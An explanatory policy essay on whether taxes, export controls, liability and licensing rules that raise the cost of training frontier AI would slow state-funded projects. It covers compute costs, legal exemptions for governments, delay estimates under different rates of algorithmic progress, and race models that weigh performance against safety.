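# Why cost-raising measures may fail against cost-insensitive state AI projects

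## What does it mean to raise the cost of training frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, gradually adjusting each model until it can write, program and reason well. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and many proposals for governing AI would raise that cost through export controls, taxes, licensing duties or legal liability. These are cost-raising measures if they slow AI development by making it more expensive, while leaving it possible for anyone who pays.

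If the price of training rises, a company that needs to earn a return may train less or delay training. A state project, meaning an AI development effort that a government funds or directs and treats as a national priority, might pay the higher price and continue. How much this difference matters for AI governance depends partly on which resources training uses.

### The inputs and their prices

The computing power used to train AI, usually called "compute", is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Recent frontier runs take about 10^26 of them. If everyone on Earth performed one operation a second, it would take about 400 million years to finish, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Developers also measure compute in chips, often using the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the unit.

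Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $490 million. The run also used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 percent of the total. These figures are rough because xAI's public statements about the run were vague.

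A developer with fewer chips can make up for it by training for longer, but only up to a point. A run of 246 million chip-hours takes a little over 100 days on 100,000 H100s, and about half that on twice as many. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who waited could start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. Building the data centre takes longer than training, about two years for one that draws a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

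The Grok 4 estimate excludes staff costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) included them for models of the GPT-4 generation. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of development cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Those models date from 2023, and the shares may have changed since. Company accounts are more recent but cruder. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $312 million, of which Epoch AI attributes $183 million to research compute and $72 million to staff.

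The cost of the final training run also leaves out failed attempts and other earlier work, including experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of that of MiniMax, another Chinese firm. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but pricing a frontier project by its final run probably underestimates its cost by a factor of four to ten.

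The cost of training frontier language models has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown faster, about fivefold a year, partly because chips have improved. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion up front. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of its $8.5 billion yearly cost, on the assumptions in Epoch AI's cost model.

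These shares determine how much a given measure raises the total cost of developing a model. Based on the shares that Cottier and colleagues found, a 25 percent rise in hardware prices would raise that cost by 12 to 17 percent, while a doubling of electricity prices would raise it by only 2 to 6 percent. A regulator who wants to change a developer's plans through price therefore has to target chips or staff, and nearly all existing proposals target chips.

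### Four ways for a rule to act

Some measures raise the price of an input. The United States now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China and takes a 25 percent cut, though ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* notes that nobody outside the deals knows what Chinese buyers pay. Tariffs on imported chips or a tax on compute would work in much the same way. A hypothetical tax of 50 cents per H100-hour would have added $123 million to the cost of training Grok 4. Some tax measures would not raise input prices. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, propose tax credits for safety research, which would reward caution without making it unprofitable to train more capable models.

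Other measures impose duties that cost money to carry out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes going further, with stricter security rules, audits of data centres and, eventually, official approval before a frontier run begins. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. If so, these duties may make training safer, but their cost alone will hardly slow anyone who can afford a frontier run.

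Liability raises a developer's expected costs. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion judgment adds an expected cost of $100 million, which the developer can reduce by taking more care or by not training the model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and does not require victims of a defective product to prove that the maker was careless. Mandatory insurance makes developers pay for the risk in advance, through premiums. American law already requires operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance for accidents.

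The remaining tools limit quantity or conduct, and developers cannot lawfully pay to exceed those limits. The clearest example is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that the middle tier could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Bans on particular chips or training runs also belong in this group, as do agreements that confine large-scale training to inspected sites.

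The wording of a rule does not determine which of these effects it has. A ban on selling advanced chips to some country, for example, amounts to a 100 percent tax if smugglers will deliver any number of chips at double the normal price. If they can deliver only 10,000 a year, whatever the buyer offers, the ban is a quantity limit. Real smuggling presumably falls between the two, with each further batch harder to get and more expensive than the last. The ban's effect therefore depends on enforcement, and Ansari notes that American chip controls rely on an ability to detect diversion through third countries that the controls themselves do not provide.

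Governments can also move a rule from one group to another on purpose. When Washington allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, it replaced a ban on that chip with a charge. A licence requirement adds only paperwork costs unless the regulator refuses the licence, which turns the requirement into a prohibition. If the only penalty for exceeding a cap is a fine, a sufficiently rich developer can treat the fine as a fee and exceed the cap anyway.

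### Some terms from economics

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent:

elasticity = (% change in quantity) ÷ (% change in price)

If the price of petrol rises 10 percent and a commuter buys 3 percent less, the commuter's elasticity is −0.3. If air fares rise 10 percent and a family flies 20 percent less, the family's elasticity is −2.

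A buyer is cost-insensitive when its price elasticity of demand is close to zero, meaning its plans change little as the price rises. People with diabetes buy insulin in roughly this way. Cost-insensitivity is a matter of degree, and it holds only over some range of prices because every buyer has a spending limit. States have one too, though it may be very high.

Even a rich buyer is sensitive to cost if its budget is fixed. If book prices rise by 25 percent, a school with a fixed book budget, even a generous one, buys 20 percent fewer books. Likewise, a state AI project with a fixed appropriation can carry on as before only if somebody increases its budget.

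An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for state enterprises under socialism. A student whose parents always clear the credit card bill is in a similar position, and will tend to look less hard at prices. A soft budget constraint is different from elasticity, which is how much a buyer's purchases change with price. Soft budgets usually make buyers respond less to price, but the funder may eventually stop paying.

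A binding limit is a constraint that a larger budget does not lift within the period that matters. For example, if a gigawatt data centre takes two years to build, the lack of one is a binding limit in a race that will end within a year, because more money would not get it built in time. If the race will last ten years, there is time to build one, so the lack of it is mostly an expense.

### The argument in steps

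With these terms, the case that cost-raising measures fail against state projects can run as follows.

1. A cost-raising measure delays a developer only if the developer has to bear the cost and buys less, or buys later, as a result.
2. A government that treats advanced AI as a national priority is able to exempt its own project from the measure or to cover the extra cost.
3. It will choose to do so, because it values the result, or fears a rival's getting there first, more than it values the money.
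4. The money will buy what the project needs, because no shortage of chips or power, no inspection regime and no lack of experts acts as a binding limit in the period that matters.
5. The measure therefore delays the state project very little.
6. Private developers answer to investors and cut back more, so the state project gains on them.

If these premises hold, a policy meant to restrain a determined state has to create or preserve a binding limit, because a higher price will not restrain it. But each premise is an empirical claim about particular governments and inputs, and could be true of one country but not another. The claim about political will seems the hardest to check in advance, because officials who call a technology vital do not always fund it accordingly.

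Private developers may also be less sensitive to cost than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. If investors will fund almost any expansion, companies may respond weakly to price, at least while the boom lasts, and so differ less from a state project. The worry about losing ground is still influential. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe American policymakers who believe they must either regulate AI and fall behind China or race ahead and invite disaster.

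### Does any government run such a project?

State involvement comes in three forms. In a state-run project, a public body employs the researchers and controls the machines, and the treasury pays the whole cost. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B this way in 2023 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of what a frontier run takes today. A state-funded firm depends on the government as its owner or main source of money, so it probably has a soft budget constraint. One example is Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. A private firm with state backing gets some help from government through contracts, cheap power or a minority stake, but it raises most of its capital from investors and still has shareholders to satisfy. Z.ai, which has taken money from the investment funds of several Chinese cities,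 is a firm of this kind.

Companies dominate the publicly visible frontier of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the most capable models to a few firms in the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute in late 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index, as excerpted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Companies' share of the computing power in Epoch AI's data set of AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent by 2025, according to figures quoted by Human Progress.

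None of this rules out a secret programme, because such counts rest largely on company disclosures and press reports, which would not include a classified project. As of December 2026, a state-run project at the frontier is unconfirmed but possible enough to plan for. The closest thing in the policy literature is Belfield's proposal that the United States and its allies pool their frontier training runs in a public-private partnership.

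Instead of starting from nothing, a government that wanted its own project could take over or direct a company that already has the chips and staff. Governments already intervene in what these companies do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic remained a private firm and still had to pay for its own training.

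## Which of these costs would a state project actually pay?

A government that taxes or regulates AI developers also decides whether the rules cover its own project. Even if they do, the money the project pays may go back to the treasury that funded it.

### Taxes

A tax that a state project pays to its own government moves money between public accounts and leaves the state as a whole no poorer. Under the hypothetical tax of 50 cents per H100-hour, a government laboratory repeating the Grok 4 run would owe the treasury $123 million. If the treasury returns the money through a larger appropriation, the laboratory can buy as many chip-hours as before.

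If nobody refunds the tax, the laboratory has to cut back like any other buyer with a fixed budget. But the finance ministry can reverse that cut at no net cost. A wholly state-owned company is in nearly the same position, since any tax it pays comes out of profits that belong to the state anyway.

Federal countries are more complicated because they have several treasuries. American states have been unable to tax the federal government's own operations since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), but they can tax its contractors. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a state tax on federal contractors at the nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico. The federal government covered those contractors' costs, so the tax ultimately came out of the federal budget.

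A state agency that owes no tax would gain nothing from a tax credit and have no tax benefits to lose. It would therefore be unaffected by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal to give developers tax credits for safety and take tax benefits back from unsafe ones. The credits are meant to correct an imbalance in private laboratories, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe.

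### Liability

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts without its consent. The United States consented in part through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims over negligence by federal employees. The act rules out punitive damages and claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the act also does not allow strict liability (liability without proof of fault), which some proposals for AI would impose.

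The protection for policy judgement can be very broad. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertiliser exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The fertiliser came from a federal programme, but the Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), and Congress had to pass a special act in 1955 to compensate them. A decision to train a model quickly, with few safety tests, might well count as the same kind of judgement.

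Even when claimants win, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing federal appropriation, not from the budget of the agency at fault. The people running a project therefore have little financial reason to slow down to avoid a judgment, though they may still fear the scandal.

Private contractors have weaker protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its maker over an escape hatch that opened outward, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. An AI company that decides for itself how to train a model may fail the first condition, because no official specified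 the design. The government can still agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, as it has done in other defence contracts.

Secrecy is a further obstacle for claimants. The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and courts have dismissed suits against private contractors when the case could not proceed without such evidence. In a suit over a classified AI project, the privilege could cover most of the evidence a claimant would need, such as evidence of how the model was trained and which warnings its developers ignored.

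### Licences, audits and reporting duties

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the exemption applies to both public and private entities. A company that builds a system only for a defence ministry is therefore exempt too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this exemption.

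The exclusion covers AI systems, whereas the Act's duties on frontier developers concern general-purpose models. This difference may matter little to a state project, because Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A government that trains a model and keeps it in-house therefore has few duties under the Act, whatever the model's purpose.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for companies that serve several customers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), points out that a system also used for law enforcement or public security must comply with the Act. A supplier to both markets would have to build two versions, which might not be profitable. Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exemption for private firms conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which confined the national-security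 exception in EU law to purely governmental activity. The Court could eventually narrow the exemption to match. Until then, the exemption's scope depends largely on how national authorities interpret "national security", which the Act does not define.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so the binding duties on frontier developers come from the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state regulation. President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). States also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress consents.

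The most important law in force is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The revenue threshold alone might exempt a government laboratory funded by appropriations from these duties.

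A private firm with a federal contract must still comply with SB 53, except to the extent that the law "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. Publishing a report on a model would presumably conflict with a contract that makes the model's existence secret. If the contract has no terms on disclosure, the firm has to publish. It may redact passages for national security, but it must keep the full text for five years. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the firm need not assess the dangers of what its federal customer lawfully does with the model.

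None of this costs much. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

Other states are following. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that adds mandatory third-party audits from 2028. Audits would cost more than paperwork, but state auditors would have no right to enter a federal laboratory without federal consent.

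China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A military laboratory, or a private company working for the military, can therefore train a model without any duties under the measures. If that company also runs a public chatbot, the measures still cover that service, which will generally need a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

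### What public bodies do when the rules cover them

Some regulations do apply to public bodies, and researchers can compare how public bodies and private firms respond to American environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same job under the same rules. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. The comparison controlled for differences such as facility size, past violations and local poverty.

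| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% relative to the average) | Yes |
| High-priority air violator | 1 percentage point more likely (20%) | Yes |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.02 more (14%) | Yes |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.18 more (29%) | Yes |
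| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 5 percentage points less likely (20%) | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones, and regulators fined them less often for air violations. The absolute differences are small. Only about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air rules in a typical year, so most public facilities complied most of the time. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every type of facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities, by Wallsten and Kosec (2008), concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro consider its detailed results broadly consistent with their own.

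Their explanation is that a private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. A public manager also risks less by violating the rules, because regulators hesitate to punish another part of government. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not realistically shut down the US Navy. If a regulator does insist, a public body can turn to its political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

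A national AI project would probably have stronger allies than a town's water department, so the gap could be wider than in this sample. But the theory assumes rules about what a facility must do, and the study did not test taxes or charges. The study is good evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies, but weaker evidence about how those bodies would react to a higher price.

### Budgets and foreign governments

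Agencies can also struggle to raise money, which suggests that state projects can't ignore costs. If compliance requires guards, inspectors or a safer data centre, someone has to provide them, even if the money only moves between public accounts. A legislature can refuse to pay, and auditors can expose what a project has spent. SB 53, for example, provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but those provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them.

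Governments can also limit their own power to grant exemptions. The Clean Air Act applies to federal facilities, and the president may exempt one only if it is in the "paramount interest" of the United States, for up to a year at a time. Lack of money justifies an exemption only if the president has asked Congress for the funds and Congress has not provided them. A similar clause in an AI law would not stop a determined president, but it would force the government to renew the exemption every year. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky suggested the gentler approach of giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

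A government does not control the costs that another government imposes on its projects. For example, Washington takes 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China. To keep the same revenue per chip, Nvidia would have to raise its price by a third, so a batch that used to cost $3 billion would cost $4 billion, with the extra $1 billion going to the US Treasury. Beijing could reimburse the buyer, but China as a whole would still be $1 billion poorer. The loss would be smaller if Nvidia absorbed part of the charge. If Beijing instead imposed a tariff of the same size on its own state laboratory, the money would stay in China.

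Other foreign measures are easier to avoid. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers if they sell in the Union or if people there use what their systems produce, so it does not apply to a state project that keeps its model at home. American courts can hear some claims against foreign states, mainly over commercial activity, but collecting the money is difficult if the state keeps few commercial assets in the United States. Foreign governments have more leverage over imports the project needs, such as advanced chips, as long as it cannot make them at home or smuggle them in.

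## How much does a higher price slow a project that can pay, and does it slow its rivals more?

A state project that can pay a higher price may still get less for its money. Suppose a government laboratory has $1 billion to rent H100s. At $2 an hour, that buys 500 million chip-hours. If the price doubles to $4, it buys 250 million.

If its budget is fixed, the laboratory can now buy only 250 million chip-hours. In general, when the price rises by a factor of k, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy 1/k as much compute.

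If the target is fixed, the laboratory still rents 500 million chip-hours and its spending rises to $2 billion. Its price elasticity of demand is zero, and it loses no time as long as someone provides the extra $1 billion.

Supply can also be fixed, for instance when chip factories already run at full capacity. Extra money then only bids up the price, and every chip the laboratory wins is one that another buyer loses. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), demand for AI capacity at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft exceeded supply early in the year. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

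A tax may not reduce compute use when the supply of chips is fixed. Suppose $2 an hour is the highest price at which chip owners can rent out their whole stock. If the government adds a tax of 50 cents an hour, the total price still can't exceed $2 without leaving some chips unrented, so the owners have to accept $1.50. Every chip stays in use, and nobody trains less this year. The owners lose some profit, however, and might build less in later years.

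### How long is the delay?

A project with a fixed budget can still reach its original target later, because a dollar buys more AI capability each year. Chips provide more compute per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers combine these two gains in a measure called effective compute, which treats doubling efficiency as equal to doubling the number of chips.

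Let g be the factor by which effective compute per dollar grows each year. After a price rise, the project's yearly budget buys 1/k of the compute it needs. After t years of progress, the same budget buys g^t/k of it. The project reaches its target when g^t = k, so the delay in years is:

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses yearly growth rates of 1.37-fold for chip performance per dollar and threefold for algorithms. Their product, g, is about 4.1. Doubling the price then delays the project by about six months (ln 2 ÷ ln g = 0.69 ÷ 1.41 = 0.49 years). If algorithmic progress stopped, g would fall to 1.37 and the delay would grow to 2.2 years.

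Chips have improved faster than that recently. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. At that rate, a doubled price would delay a project by about 1.7 years if it relied on hardware progress alone. But performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A project that faces a price rise during a slow period may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

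If a doubling of the price delays a project by six months, the project stays six months behind where it would have been, and each further doubling adds another six months.

The formula also assumes a constant annual budget. If the budget grew 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training has, a doubled price would delay the project by only about three months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines slightly different growth rates for chips, spending and algorithms into overall growth of about tenfold a year, which gives a delay of three and a half months.

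If a project keeps up with the frontier whatever the price, a higher price slows it only once it reaches its spending limit. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, doubling the price makes it reach that limit about seven months sooner.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The delay depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how much the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. Researchers disagree widely about this rate.

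At the lower end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate from 231 language models that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the cost of running open models on benchmarks, excluding savings from cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

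*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no gain to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from advanced AI. It measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability.

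The table applies the formula to these rates, with chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Matching estimate | Delay if price rises 25% | Delay if price doubles | Delay if price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Progress stops | 6.7 months | 21 months | 69 months |
| 2× | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
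| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 1.8 months | 5.6 months | 18 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.2 months | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.0 month | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 0.6 months | 1.9 months | 6 months |

On any of these estimates, doubling the price delays a fixed-budget project by two to eight months. The delay exceeds a year only if algorithmic progress nearly stops or the price rises several times over.

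The estimates vary so much partly because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks quickly become too easy, as Epoch AI explains. A more basic problem is that some innovations help large projects much more than small ones, which suggests that the table understates the delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

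If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the measured algorithmic progress came from growing compute budgets. A project that can buy less compute would then gain less from the same discoveries. It might also make fewer discoveries of its own, since the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. For both reasons, its delay would be closer to the 21 months in the table's first row.

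But the evidence for this is limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for frontier-sized models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A state project can also copy methods that others publish instead of discovering everything itself.

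A higher price would delay a project longer if governments also slowed research. Parshall cites rates for a world under an AI treaty, where chips improve by 6 percent a year and algorithms by 50 percent. At those rates, doubling the price would delay a project by about 18 months. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes a similar argument about restraint in general, that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

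### What could a state spend?

A state with a large enough budget can avoid the delay altogether. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, used two American precedents to estimate how large such a budget might be. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year, and the same share of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion. NASA cost about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion on the same basis.

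Private companies now spend more than either. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level two years earlier. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put an earlier forecast of $670 billion at about 2 percent of US GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion, almost as much as the Apollo programme would cost today.

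Not all of this money goes to AI, and much of the AI spending pays for serving customers. Anthropic's compute bill is a closer comparison, though it also includes serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at close to $40 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, the bill would pass the Manhattan Project figure in about ten months. A country with a tenth of America's GDP that devoted the same share of it as the Manhattan Project did would spend about $12 billion a year, which is already less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill.

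A large state can pool companies' chips, which the companies cannot do themselves. Berg and Ho calculated that an American national project could combine chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway and train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times more than the largest run at the time they wrote. Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute. The calculation assumes ample money and political support, and it leaves out the effect of extra demand on chip prices, which could be large if supply is tight.

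The other possible difference is that a state can continue a project without revenue, while companies have to persuade investors that the money will come back. In October 2026, worries about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology stocks (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). A state project has no share price to protect, although a legislature can also lose patience.

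So far, however, investors' doubts have not stopped the companies from spending. S&P Global noted in March that analysts could not yet link AI investments to significant returns, while spending kept setting records. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large firms had committed that much to data centres, leases and energy by the end of October. These commitments make it harder for the firms to cut spending quickly when prices rise.

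Companies may also have good commercial reasons to pay more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Doubling its electricity price reduced that value by $441 million, and moderate tariffs on servers reduced it by $172 million. A one-year delay reduced it by $543 million, mainly because the owner would earn revenue later, so a company in this position would rather pay a moderate charge than wait. The results are tentative because much of the relevant data is private, but they suggest that small price rises would hardly slow either kind of developer. The difference between them is more likely to appear when prices rise a lot.

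### A race between two developers

Even if a higher price slows a state project very little, it could change who is ahead. Suppose a state project and a private lab are competing to build an AI system first. Each can afford 100 units of compute, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute, so each starts with a chance of 1/2.

If the price doubles for both the state and the private lab and their budgets stay fixed, each buys 50 units instead of 100. The odds remain even, and both reach any given level about six months later. If the price doubles only for the private lab, it buys 50 units while the state still buys 100, and the state's chance of winning rises to 100/150, or 2/3. With three private labs in the race instead of one, the same measure raises the state's chance from 1/4 to 2/5.

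This result depends on who imposes the cost. If the United States taxed its own labs, a Chinese state project would not pay the tax and would gain on them. An American charge on chips exported to China would instead cut the Chinese project's chance from 1/2 to 1/3.

The size of the shift also depends on how much compute affects performance. If performance grows only with the square root of compute, doubling the private lab's price raises the state's chance to 59 percent instead of 67 percent.

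The example so far holds budgets fixed. If both developers instead choose how much to spend by weighing the cost against a prize they value equally, the state's chance still rises to 2/3, but both buy less compute. The private lab buys 56 percent less than before, and the state buys 11 percent less, even though its own price has not changed, because it needs less compute to beat a weaker rival. A cost that falls only on private labs could therefore slow a state project slightly, if the state cares about winning the race rather than reaching a particular level of AI.

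### Do higher prices make developers more careful?

The odds of winning are only part of the problem, since a developer under pressure may also neglect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added safety to this kind of contest. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

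safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the simpler contest. The winner collects a prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts everyone.

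For identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a higher price makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the fall in performance makes safety so much easier that the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41 percent, which raises a 90 percent chance to nearly 93 percent. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research matters more, and a 90 percent chance falls to about 88 percent.

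Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. People who expect more capable systems to be much harder to control should think it is high, which gives them a reason to favour higher prices. If safety research needs a lot of compute and works about as well on stronger models, a higher price could make things worse.

The results for unequal developers are more relevant to a state project. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do harm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, warns that a small lead can be especially dangerous because those behind may cut back on safety to catch up. A tax that only private labs pay could give a state project such a lead.

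A very large lead for the state may be less reassuring than Jensen and colleagues' result implies because, as they point out, the result assumes that performance matters only for winning. A government that wants advanced AI as soon as possible, for example for military use, would have reason to keep pushing even without a close rival.

In the model, giving a more careful state the advantage reliably helps only if its rivals greatly underestimate how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in caution is moderate, helping the more careful state can reduce overall safety because its rival takes more risks to keep up.

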